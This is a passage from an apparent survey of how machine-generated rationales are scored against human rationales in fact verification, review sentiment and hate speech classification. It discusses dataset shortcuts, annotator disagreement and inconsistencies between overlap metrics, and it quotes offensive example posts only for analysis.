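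The interface had a much larger effect. The median share marked was 14.2% when participants could drag the cursor across several words and 5.7% when they had to click each word. All participants marked "worst" in "worst movie I have seen", but nine of the 18 who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with three of the 18 who had to click. A machine that highlighted only "worst" would have a recall of 1 against the shortest of these rationales and 0.2 against the longest.

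Participants nearly always agreed on whether a review was positive, but alpha for their rationales was about 0.3, far below the kappa of 0.71 for film reviews in ERASER. The reviews, instructions and coefficients differ, and ERASER compared annotations with the majority, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Sullivan and colleagues also compared how often people marked each word under different instructions. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.65 with three random participants per version, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 18. A gold rationale from two or three people therefore depends a good deal on which people took part.

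FEVER's interface could also have affected the gold rationales, although Sullivan and colleagues studied only sentiment, and phrase length matters less when annotators mark whole sentences. The interface showed annotators the introductions to the claim's main Wikipedia page and the pages linked from it, but they had to enter a web address to use evidence from anywhere else. Thorne and colleagues also advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim. Both choices favour evidence that is easy to reach.

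### Verdicts that do not depend on the evidence

Thorne and colleagues counted a verdict of supported or refuted as correct only if the system also found the right evidence. Under this rule, their best system's accuracy fell from 50.9% to 31.9%. A system can still get credit for a correct verdict if it finds the right evidence but bases the verdict on something else.

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge FEVER claims without any evidence. It got 61.7% right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer, and was only about 8 points behind a leading system that read the evidence. It seems to have done so well mainly because of how the claims were worded. Annotators who turned true statements into false ones often wrote phrases like "did not" or "failed to", and 83% of the uses of "did not"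 in the training data were in refuted claims. Thorne and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem, and their interface flagged altered claims that contained "not".

Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which a claim's wording alone did not reveal the verdict. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence, so that every claim appeared once with evidence for it and once with evidence against it. A model that ignored the evidence would score 50%. A version of BERT trained with the evidence scored 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims, but 58.3% on the new pairs. Such a model could highlight the correct evidence sentence and still base its verdict on a word in the claim, such as "not".

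Later models gained more from the evidence. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 61.5% on FEVER from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. Without the claims that lack enough information, as in ERASER, the figures were 79.1% and 92.2%. The shortcut of using only the claim is therefore strongest in the version of the task that ERASER uses. On *FEVEROUS* (2021), a dataset with evidence from text and tables, a model given only the claim reached 58%, barely above the 56% from always choosing the most common label.

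Better datasets have not removed the problem, because newer language models may have learned in training whether a claim is true. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that every model tested did better than chance when given only the claim, including on FEVEROUS. Adding the correct evidence raised their scores by up to 20 percentage points.

In Evidence Inference, the question alone gives clues to the answer, because some kinds of treatment are more likely to have significant effects. Lehman and colleagues' model reached an F1 of 0.472 for its answers without the trial report, compared with 0.520 for the best model that used it. The gap was wider in DeYoung and colleagues' *Evidence Inference 2.0*, where the F1 was 0.51 from the question alone and 0.78 with the report. Lehman and colleagues also trained a model's attention on the passages that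 doctors had marked. This raised the probability that a marked word received more attention than an unmarked one from 0.76 to 0.88, but the F1 for the answers stayed at about 0.51.

Deng and colleagues tested whether a model relies on evidence by removing the sentences it had cited and asking it to judge the claim again, for four rounds. A model that does should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, in two ways. Standard training used claims with their evidence. The other method added copies without the evidence and taught the model to answer "not enough information" for them. The table gives the results on FEVER.

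| Training | Evidence F1 | Accuracy | Share of accuracy lost when cited evidence was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.0 | 96.2% | 10.8% |
| With evidence-free copies | 78.1 | 95.7% | 99.1% |

The model whose verdicts hardly depended on its cited evidence had slightly higher overlap. But the contrast probably exaggerates how much the standard model relied on memory. Deng and colleagues left out the claims that FEVER labels as lacking enough information, so standard training never rewarded the model for giving that label. Some documents may also have contained a second proof after the first removal, although the standard model had still lost only 11% of its accuracy after four rounds. Models without this fine-tuning fell in between, with GPT-4o-mini losing 55% of its accuracy after the first removal and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite losing 75%.

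A reader checking a single verdict needs only a passage that proves the claim, even if the model never used it. Whether the model relies on the evidence matters more when facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won a Wimbledon title, which was true until July 2019. A model answering from older knowledge could highlight the sentence about her victory, match the human rationale perfectly and still call the claim true.

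## Sentiment in reviews

Sentiment classification, the task in Zaidan and colleagues' 2007 study, lies between fact verification and the classification of sexism or hate speech. People usually agree on whether a review is favourable, and many reviews contain plainly evaluative words like "superb" or "dreary". But a review seldom has one sentence that proves the label. Its verdict rests on many remarks, so different selections of words can justify the same label.

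### Testing human rationales on models

If human rationales are a good standard for judging machine rationales, one might expect a model to classify a review well from the marked words alone and badly without them. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets. Two consist of film reviews: the full-length reviews used by Zaidan and colleagues, and the 9,620 short snippets of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). WikiAttack contains comments on Wikipedia edits, 1,049 of which have rationales marking personal attacks. FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI require a model to relate two texts, such as a claim and a document.

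The SST rationales come from people only indirectly. People rated the sentiment of every phrase in a snippet, and an algorithm then kept a phrase if its rating was stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. For example, it would keep "top notch" if people rated it more positive than either word alone.

Carton and colleagues kept ERASER's notation but changed its formulas so that both scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

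- sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(r alone));
- comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x without r)).

They tried four kinds of classifier, from logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, to RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but in five of the six datasets human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for the simpler classifiers. Comprehensiveness was very low for the simpler classifiers and between 0.3 and 0.5 for RoBERTa. The same human rationale can therefore score well or badly depending on the model. The scores also kept changing during training after RoBERTa's accuracy had settled.

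The scores also varied by class. Removing the rationale from a film review reduced RoBERTa's confidence more if the review was negative. In WikiAttack, a harmless comment has no attack to mark, so its rationale is usually empty. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. The sufficiency is high because the model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, so it doesn't measure the quality of the rationale.

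### Correcting for the model's default prediction

Carton and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how much the whole text adds to the model's confidence. They called this the null difference, N:

- N = max(0, m(x) − m(empty text));
- normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − (1 − N)) / N;
- normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / N.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive, but gives 0.75 for the rationale alone and 0.80 for the remaining words. The uncorrected sufficiency is 0.85 and the comprehensiveness is 0.10. If the classifier gives an empty text 0.60, then N, the confidence that the text adds, is 0.30, and the normalised scores are 0.50 and 0.33. If it gives an empty text 0.10, then N is 0.80, and the normalised scores are 0.81 and 0.13. The rationale alone provides half of the added confidence in the first case and about four-fifths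 in the second, although the uncorrected scores are identical.

After this correction, the empty WikiAttack rationales no longer looked sufficient, and a difference between supported and refuted claims in FEVER mostly disappeared. The difference between positive and negative film reviews remained, so the model's default prediction does not explain it.

The team also compared RoBERTa's accuracy on full texts and on rationales alone. Using only the rationales improved accuracy on the full-length film reviews but reduced it on SST, likely because the texts differ in length. An average film review has 774 words, of which annotators marked 82, so keeping only the rationale removes a lot of plot summary. An average SST snippet has 19 words, and removing two-thirds of them can remove context that the model needs. Whether human rationales are enough for a model can therefore differ even between datasets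 with the same subject and the same two labels.

### Fidelity curves

A single sufficiency score cannot show whether a rationale contains unnecessary words. Carton and colleagues therefore removed a growing share of each rationale's words at random, in steps of 5%, and plotted how the two normalised scores fell, calling the plots fidelity curves. The shapes of the curves suggest how the words in a rationale work together. The examples in the table are invented.

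| Type of rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief: it has no spare words | falls fast | falls fast | "superb" in an otherwise neutral review |
| Redundant: several words each show the label | falls slowly | falls fast | "superb", "moving" and "brilliant" |
| Padded: many words are irrelevant | falls slowly | falls slowly | "a superb film that we saw on Friday" |
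| Dependent: the words work only together | falls fast | falls slowly | "not too bad" |

In the redundant example, dropping "brilliant" from the rationale barely affects sufficiency, because "superb" and "moving" still show that the review is positive. But comprehensiveness falls, because the model can still use "brilliant" when the rationale is removed from the review.

The curves suggested redundancy in both film-review datasets and WikiAttack, most strongly in the full-length reviews, and dependence in MultiRC and e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues caution that six datasets are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the annotation instructions.

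The problem of alternative proofs is worse in reviews than in fact verification, because a long film review can have dozens of words that each show the verdict. If a person marks "superb", "moving" and "brilliant" and a machine marks only one of them, F1 is 0.5, although the other two add little to an explanation of why the review is positive. If a person marks "not too bad" and a machine leaves out "not", F1 is 0.8, although the missing word reverses the meaning. Token F1 gives partial credit the same way in both cases, so it can be too low when the marked words are redundant and too high when they depend on each other.

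### Whether a gold rationale should describe a model

Carton and colleagues conclude that researchers should not simply treat human rationales as a gold standard. One could reply that annotators marked words to justify a label to another person, not to describe a model. A low sufficiency score is therefore not a fault in their work, just as a model's wrong answer is not a fault in the label.

The reply is right about what annotators were doing, but it also limits what overlap can show. A machine rationale that overlaps perfectly with a human one contains exactly the same words, so it has the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness, however low they are.

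The tests themselves can also cause low scores. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) re-examined the sufficiency of human rationales, including those for SST. For one snippet, the probability of a positive label was higher with only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than with the whole sentence. When given only the rationales, BERT generally lost confidence in the correct label, while ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, generally gained some.

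Kamp and colleagues expected models to do best on texts where the rationale was nearly enough alone. Instead, the models often did best where removing the other words most reduced the probability of the correct label. The researchers infer that this drop, called sufficiency, mainly measures the influence of the surrounding words. Part of the result probably follows from the formula, because a probability can fall far only if it starts high, and a model that gives the correct label a high probability is usually right. This part of the study used tasks other than review sentiment, such as detecting arguments and hate speech, so it gives a reason for caution about sufficiency but no direct evidence about reviews.

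### Overlap and faithfulness side by side

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, scored several explanation methods on overlap and faithfulness, using film reviews and a BERT classifier. Their own method, MaRC, searches for words that preserve the model's prediction when the rest are masked, and favours unbroken phrases. Input × gradient multiplies each input value by how strongly the output responds to it. Shapley value sampling adds words in random order and records how much each one changes the output. The table shows four of the results. Lower sufficiency scores are better, as in ERASER.

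| Method | Token F1 | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Input × gradient | 0.436 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

LIME and input × gradient have the same token F1, but LIME does much better on both faithfulness tests. Shapley value sampling has the lowest overlap of the four and the best faithfulness scores. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that it works much like the tests, which gives it an advantage. LIME shares some of this advantage because it also alters the text and observes the output. Even so, the overlap scores do not predict the faithfulness scores.

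The overlap scores may also be no better than a trivial baseline. Brinner and Zarrieß report that the gold rationales cover 31.4% of the words. At that share, highlighting an entire review would give an F1 of 0.48, slightly above the best method in the table. DeYoung and colleagues report 19.1%, which would lower the baseline to 0.32. Whether the best method beats the baseline therefore depends on which figure is right for the test reviews.

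Both 2025 studies used small models, with up to about 160 million parameters. They show that the problems persist with newer explanation methods and a newer version of BERT, but they did not test large language models.

### Whose rationale is gold

The choice of annotators also affects the score. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected new labels and rationales for 480 sentences from DynaSent, a set of product and service reviews, 263 from SST and 500 questions from CoS-E. They recruited six groups of annotators, who were Black, Latino or White and either under 36 or over 37. One person from each group annotated each text, choosing their own label instead of justifying one they had been given. The team excluded people who failed an attention check or whose answers about age or ethnicity did not match their recruitment profiles, which left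 744 annotators.

To compare rationales fairly, Jakobsen and colleagues kept only the texts whose label all six annotators agreed on: 209 from DynaSent, 152 from SST and 161 from CoS-E. The average F1 between two groups' rationales was about 0.63 on DynaSent, 0.57 on SST and 0.46 on CoS-E. Since annotators marked about a third of the words, these scores correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45, 0.4 and 0.2. People who agree that a review is positive still mark noticeably different words, though they agree more on reviews than on commonsense questions.

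It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from age or ethnicity. When the team paired each group's rationales with randomly chosen ones from the other groups, average F1 ranged only from 0.54 for younger Black annotators to 0.58 for both White groups. No two people from the same group marked the same text, so the team could not test whether people agree more within a group than across groups. Sullivan and colleagues found large differences between individuals who had the same instructions, and some of the variation here probably also comes from individual differences.

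Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the human rationales with those of 16 models. On the review datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except that on SST they matched younger White annotators better than older White annotators. Across the models, the average gap between the best- and worst-matched groups was 0.054. The researchers interpret this as a bias that accuracy scores do not show.

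Differences in rationale length could produce the same pattern. For each group, the team selected the model's highest-scoring words, up to the average share of the text that the group marked. A method that picked that share of words at random would have an F1 about equal to the share, so groups that marked more words would appear to match better. The table gives the average share of words marked.

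| Annotators | DynaSent | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% |
| Black, younger | 32.5% | 25.1% |
| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% |
| Latino, younger | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% |
| White, younger | 29.1% | 32.7% |

Older annotators marked more words than younger ones in every case except among White annotators on SST, the one case where the models' preference for older annotators also reversed. On CoS-E, the shares of words marked differed by only about two percentage points, and the models showed no large differences between groups. The models' average F1 was 0.29, about what random selection would give. A real preference for some groups' reasons may still exist, but token F1 does not establish it. The annotations are public, so a comparison corrected for chance could test for it.

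In the same study, larger models classified more accurately, but their rationales usually overlapped less with human ones. With one explanation method, attention rollout, which combines attention weights across a model's layers, the decline was significant on all three datasets. With the other, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back to the input words, overlap fell with model size on DynaSent, did not change on SST and rose on CoS-E.

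### The same reviews in three languages

For *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (2022), Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues had 250 SST sentences translated into Danish and Italian, corrected the translations by hand and asked native speakers to mark rationales. Two annotators per language reached kappas of 0.73 for English, 0.71 for Danish and 0.64 for Italian. These are much higher than the approximate figures for SST in the study of demographic groups, but there were few annotators and they had linguistic training.

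The team also tested directly whether the rationales helped people. Nine participants guessed whether reviews were positive or negative, and were right for 82% of the examples with highlights and 70% of those without. The experiment had only 28 examples.

Jørgensen and colleagues then trained two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and explained their predictions with LIME and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. On average, a word inside the human rationale had a 67% chance of getting a higher importance score than a word outside it, compared with 50% for random scores. Accuracy correlated only weakly with overlap, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.15. For example, mBERT trained on English reviews was 81.5% accurate in English and 74.3% in Italian, but its SHAP scores matched the human rationales slightly better in Italian.

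Annotators also ranked up to five words by importance, which partly answers Sen and colleagues' objection that token overlap counts every word equally. The team compared these rankings with the models' rankings using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top few words. LIME agreed slightly better than SHAP with the human rankings, although SHAP was better at finding the words annotators had marked. Which method appears closer to human reasoning therefore depends on which human judgement the score uses.

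Danish usually had the lowest overlap, averaging 57.5% across all the scores, compared with 59.5% for English and 59.3% for Italian. Disagreement between annotators is an unlikely cause, since the Danish annotators agreed with each other more than the Italian ones did. Different people marked each language, so the gap of about two points may reflect the annotators' habits as well as the models.

Small words contribute to the mismatch between human and machine rationales. In "A deep and meaningful film", a person may mark the whole phrase "deep and meaningful", although "and" expresses no opinion. In one set of machine scores, "and" ranked highest in the English sentence, while the Danish equivalent of "meaningful" ranked highest in the translation. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that rationales from multilingual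 models contain more pronouns, prepositions and similar words, while those from monolingual models contain more nouns and adjectives. A multilingual model could therefore get a lower overlap score than a monolingual one even if it classified equally well.

Newer language models have narrowed the gap in accuracy between languages. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) compares the models' own highlights with human ones, and also reports that Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 classified Danish and Italian reviews about as well as English ones. Accuracy and overlap were only weakly related in the earlier models, so similar accuracy across languages is little reason to expect similar overlap.

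### What a high score means for a review

For a plainly worded review, high chance-corrected overlap means that a method highlights words that people recognise as evaluative. Such highlights could help a reader quickly find the opinions in a long review. But a fixed list of evaluative words could do much the same without using the model, and it would produce identical highlights for a good classifier and a broken one.

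Mixed reviews show more clearly that models with the same overlap score can reach their answers differently. Jakobsen and colleagues' instructions to annotators include a restaurant review that calls the entrees "delicious" but the service "so bad that it's not worth going". The label is negative because the complaint outweighs the praise. One model might weigh the two remarks, while another might ignore praise whenever the word "bad" appears. Both could highlight the complaint and match the human rationale perfectly. Changing the review to "the service is bad, but the food is so good that we'll be back" would reveal the difference, because only the first model would change its answer.

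## Hate speech and sexism

People who read the same review usually agree on whether it is favourable, even if they mark different words. With hate speech and sexism, they often disagree about the label too. Sen and colleagues treat sexism as a contested concept, citing a 1955 paper by the philosopher W. B. Gallie on concepts whose proper use people continue to dispute. Two people can agree on what "women are terrible drivers" means and still disagree about whether it is sexist or just a bad joke. Researchers can't look up the answer in a dictionary or document, so those who need a gold rationale usually have annotators vote.

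### Two datasets and their annotators

Much of the research in this area uses HateXplain. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 English posts from Twitter and Gab, a largely unmoderated social network, using word lists from earlier hate speech research. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the final label. The researchers set aside 919 posts on which all three workers disagreed. If the majority considered a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted words that could justify that label. These were not always the people who had labelled the post, so some may have justified a label they would not have chosen.

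HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Portuguese comments, half of them offensive, from the Instagram accounts of Brazilian politicians. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement in the two datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators | Possible labels | Alpha for labels | Alpha for rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | three crowd workers | hateful, offensive, normal | 0.42 | 0.49 |
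| HateBRXplain | two experts | offensive, not offensive | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Mathew and colleagues report a slightly higher figure of 0.46 for the HateXplain labels. The experts agreed with each other more than the crowd workers did on both labels and rationales, but expertise may not be the only reason, since the experts also had fewer labels to choose from and read comments on one subject.

The HateXplain workers agreed slightly more on the words than on the labels, which is surprising if disputes about a concept lead people to mark different words. This is probably partly because they marked only posts that a majority had already judged hateful or offensive, and many of those posts contain an obvious slur. The three content words that workers marked most often in hateful posts appear in 30% of those posts, and the equivalent figure for offensive posts is 47%. People can easily agree on which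 word makes a post objectionable but disagree about whether the post is hateful or merely offensive.

The same words can justify labelling a post either hateful or offensive. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves out HateXplain's offensive class because the two classes and their rationales are confounded. Mathew and colleagues give an example of a mistake that overlap cannot reveal, in which BERT relied on several of the words that annotators had marked in an antisemitic post but labelled it offensive instead of hateful.

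### What a majority vote discards

Muscato and colleagues reproduce a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of "illegal immigration and islamic culture refugees" as "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists. Two annotators labelled it hateful and one offensive. The table shows which words each annotator marked. The last column gives the soft rationale, the share of annotators who marked each word.

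| Words | Annotator 1 (hateful) | Annotator 2 (offensive) | Annotator 3 (hateful) | Majority rationale | Soft weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | yes | yes | yes | in | 1.00 |
| illegal | yes | no | yes | in | 0.67 |
| liberal | yes | yes | no | in | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | no | yes | no | out | 0.33 |

The majority rationale is identical to annotator 1's. All three discarded words came from annotator 2, the only one who labelled the post offensive, and they include "idiot", the post's one plain insult. Someone who considers the post rude rather than hateful might well see that word as the main reason. A machine that marked exactly the words annotator 2 marked would get an F1 of only 0.71 and an IoU of only 0.56 against the majority rationale.

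How the annotators' votes are counted also matters. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) includes a word if at least half of the annotators who provided a rationale marked it. A word therefore needs two votes when three annotators provided rationales but only one when two did, so with two annotators the "majority" rationale contains every word that either of them marked. HateXplain has posts of both kinds. Mathew and colleagues' original benchmark instead counts a machine's span as correct if it matches any one of the human rationales closely enough.

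Muscato and colleagues also report average IoUs between annotators of 0.35 and 0.67, but a misprint names HateBRXplain for both. The lower figure almost certainly belongs to HateXplain, which the paper lists first elsewhere and which has the lower alpha for rationales. These IoUs correspond to F1 scores of roughly 0.52 and 0.80. Some models score above 0.52 on HateXplain, but this does not mean that they recognise hate speech better than people do, because a majority rationale leaves out individual quirks and is therefore easier to match than another person's marks.

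### Overlap scores that contradict one another

Muscato and colleagues trained models on several versions of the human marks to find out how the choice of gold rationale affects the results. They used hard (majority) rationales, soft rationales, the union (every word that any annotator had marked), and randomly sampled words.

They used two training methods with BERT and a Portuguese model of the same type. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) first teaches the model to fill in hidden parts of human rationales, then to classify posts. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), Eilertsen and colleagues' method, teaches both at once and penalises the model when its attention differs from the human marks. With both methods, the model's attention weights served as the machine rationale. The table shows some of the results and, for soft rationales, gives the SRA version with the highest overlap.

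| Dataset | Method | Trained on | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | MRP | majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| HateXplain | MRP | union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| HateXplain | SRA | majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| HateXplain | SRA | random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain | SRA | soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | majority | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
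| HateBRXplain | SRA | union | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| HateBRXplain | SRA | soft | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

In the first two rows, MRP's IoU-F1 is more than three times as high when it learns from the union of the marks, but its AUPRC is about three times as high when it learns from the majority vote. Token F1 hardly changes. The correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 across the configurations tested on HateXplain, although there were only about ten of them.

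Some disagreement between these scores is legitimate because they measure different things. Suppose the gold rationale is a four-word phrase. Machine A ranks those four words above all the others but marks only the first and third. Its AUPRC is 1. If each unbroken run of words counts as a span, its IoU-F1 is 0, because each of its one-word spans covers only a quarter of the phrase. Machine B marks the whole phrase and the two words before it, and ranks those two extra words highest. Its IoU is 0.67, which counts as a match, so its IoU-F1 is 1, but its AUPRC is only about 0.5.

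This does not easily explain an AUPRC of 0.239. HateXplain annotators marked about 5.5 words per post, and the average post has 23.4, so random importance scores would get an AUPRC of at least about 0.23. Randomly chosen words would get a token F1 of at most about 0.38, and only if the whole post were selected. It is hard to see how a model could rank words no better than chance and still reach a token F1 of 0.534. The two scores may have used different gold rationales or different versions of the model's output.

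There are other signs that the scoring differed between rows. Eilertsen and colleagues had already published the same figures for MRP trained on majority rationales, identical to three decimal places on accuracy, overlap and faithfulness. Muscato and colleagues therefore probably took that row from earlier work, while the union row came from their own code. Their appendix also defines IoU-F1 as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For any single text, this equals token F1:

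2 × IoU / (1 + IoU) = 2 × |H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|) = F1

If they had used this formula throughout, IoU-F1 and token F1 would be nearly the same in every row, but in the first row IoU-F1 is 0.141 and token F1 is 0.504.

A second study suggests that the switch from majority to union is not the main cause of the reversal in Muscato and colleagues' table. Tsukamoto and Li, in *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, trained BERT to predict HateXplain's labels and rationales together, and changed only how they combined the annotators' marks. Switching from majority rationales to the union left IoU-F1 at 0.141 and raised AUPRC from 0.859 to 0.873. They found no similar reversal, though they used a different training method and ran each version only once. Someone comparing published IoU-F1 scores on HateXplain could easily mistake a change in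 the scoring code for a better explanation.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions of the human marks generally improve both classification and explanations, but the evidence on overlap is mixed. On HateXplain, soft training gave SRA the highest token F1 and AUPRC in the table, but the version trained on randomly sampled words had the highest IoU-F1. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, majority training did best on all three scores. Tsukamoto and Li found that averaged marks produced the most accurate classifier but the lowest overlap on all three scores.

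### "Women are terrible drivers"

Sen and colleagues use a sentence containing "women" and "terrible drivers" to show that a rationale can include an offensive word without capturing what makes the sentence offensive. They suggest marking both phrases, since together they express a stereotype. Marking only "terrible" identifies the criticism but leaves out the generalisation about women. The same word also appears in inoffensive sentences such as "The brakes are terrible".

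Against the gold rationale "women", "terrible" and "drivers", some possible machine rationales score as follows:

| Machine marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "women" | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| "terrible drivers" | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| all four words | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The first two rationales, "terrible" and "women", get the same score but suggest different faults. A model that relies on "terrible" may flag any complaint, while one that relies on "women" may flag any mention of women, including "women are excellent drivers". As with "not too bad", the words matter in combination. "Terrible drivers" gets a high score, but it would equally fit a complaint about taxi drivers.

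Even the full gold rationale leaves out part of what makes the comment sexist. "Some women are terrible drivers" contains all three marked words, but it makes a much weaker claim that is true of any large group. The original generalises partly because it lacks a word like "some", and annotators cannot highlight an absent word. The original also draws on a stereotype that readers already know. "Accountants are terrible drivers" has the same grammar, but most people would find it puzzling rather than prejudiced.

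Irony can reverse the label without changing the key words. Most readers would take the sentence "'Women are terrible drivers,' said the man who had just reversed into a lamp post" as a joke at the man's expense. A classifier that flagged it as sexist and highlighted "women", "terrible" and "drivers" would match an annotator who took it literally. An annotator who understood the joke would label it normal and, under HateXplain's rules, mark nothing. Since normal posts have no human rationales, overlap scores cannot assess the explanations for harmless posts that a model wrongly flags, although these explanations matter to people whose posts a platform removes.

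Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate a model's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts. One post with implied sexism suggested that girls who join the Boy Scouts should bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model's highlights included "joining", "bring", "real" and "women", but not "girls" or "sandwiches". On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much sense the highlights made, two people gave a 4 and the others gave a 3, a 2 and a 1. For a post containing a slur against Muslims, four people gave a 4 and one gave a 3, although the highlights included filler such as "if", "do" and "who". The researchers chose these two posts to illustrate high and low agreement, so they do not show how common either pattern is, but they suggest that an obvious slur can make people forgiving of an otherwise poor highlight.

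The evidence for a label sometimes lies outside the post. Mathew and colleagues point out that Black users often use a word among themselves that would be a slur from someone else, and that a model may classify an affectionate sentence containing it as hateful. Telling the two uses apart may require knowing who is speaking and to whom, which HateXplain's annotators did not know. The team excluded posts with links, pictures or videos because annotators might not be able to see what the posts referred to, and acknowledged that their models did not use profiles or earlier posts. Whether an annotator is right to mark the word as the reason for a "hateful" label may therefore depend on who wrote the post.

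Alternatively, people can write down what a post implies. In Social Bias Frames (2020), listed in a Utrecht University table of rationale datasets, crowd workers described in simple phrases what posts implied about a group, producing about 34,000 implications. For the post about the Boy Scouts, someone could write "women should serve men", which appears nowhere in the text. However, token overlap is less suitable for comparing written implications, because two people can express the same idea in different words.

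*Eyes Don't Lie* (Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, 2024) introduced Gaze4Hate, a dataset that records people's eye movements as they read a text, along with their ratings of how hateful it is and the words they marked. Muscato and colleagues left it out of their comparison partly because it has many more annotators per text than HateXplain. This is an advantage for studying contested concepts, because with enough ratings and marks from the same people, researchers can test whether those who find a text equally hateful also mark the same words.

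Eye movements would not be a neutral gold rationale, though. People look longer at long, rare or difficult words, as well as at words that offend them. Someone reading the joke about the lamp post might look back at "women" to check who is being mocked. The gaze data would show that the reader attended to the word, but not whether they considered it a reason to call the sentence sexist.

### Slurs, experts and written policies

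Overlap is easiest to justify as a measure when a post uses an explicit slur as an insult. Annotators can point to the word, and a good explanation of the label should usually include it, so low overlap is a useful warning. High overlap is less informative because a simple list of slurs would find the same words, including in friendly conversations and in posts that quote abuse to condemn it.

In some tasks, the system only has to find the relevant words. Sen and colleagues mention the Toxic Spans task, part of the SemEval 2021 competition, in which systems had to identify the toxic parts of a text. The spans a system selects are its answer, so comparing them with human spans measures its accuracy, provided people accept the human spans as correct. The comparison does not measure how well the spans explain a separate decision to remove a post, because a system could find every insult in a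 post without determining whether the post breaks a rule.

Trained annotators may also provide a more consistent standard. The higher agreement in HateBRXplain is encouraging, and an IoU of 0.67 between experts leaves room for a machine to do noticeably better or worse. But experts can agree because they share a background or learned the same conventions. If two experts consistently overlook a coded insult that its targets would recognise, their agreement will be high even though their gold rationale is incomplete.

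Agreement also depends on what experts look for. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) adds moral annotations to the same 7,000 Portuguese comments, so researchers can compare them with the existing hate speech rationales. For example, a comment might insult a politician and accuse him of betraying the country. The insult makes the comment offensive, while the accusation appeals to loyalty. A machine that highlights only the accusation would match the moral rationale but not the hate speech rationale.

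A written policy can settle which question annotators should answer. Suppose a platform bans posts that present people as inferior because of their sex. Annotators then have to decide whether a post breaks this rule, not what sexism is. To break the rule, a post must refer to a sex and attribute a failing to it. In "women are terrible drivers", "women" meets the first requirement and "terrible drivers" meets the second.

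The score, too, could follow the rule by requiring at least one marked word for each element, much as FEVER gives credit only for a complete set of evidence. The rationales "terrible" and "terrible drivers" would then fail, despite F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.80. The score would better measure whether an explanation covers the rule, but it still would not detect the difference between "women" and "some women".

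People can also disagree about how to apply a policy, for example about whether poor driving counts as inferiority. The platform can settle this by issuing a ruling and asking annotators to follow it. Overlap then measures how well the machine's highlights match the reasons that count under the policy. This is a legitimate use of overlap, but a user who thinks the policy is too strict or too lenient has no reason to accept the explanation as an account of sexism. If the platform changes the policy, the old gold rationales may no longer be valid for the same posts.

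### What soft scoring adds

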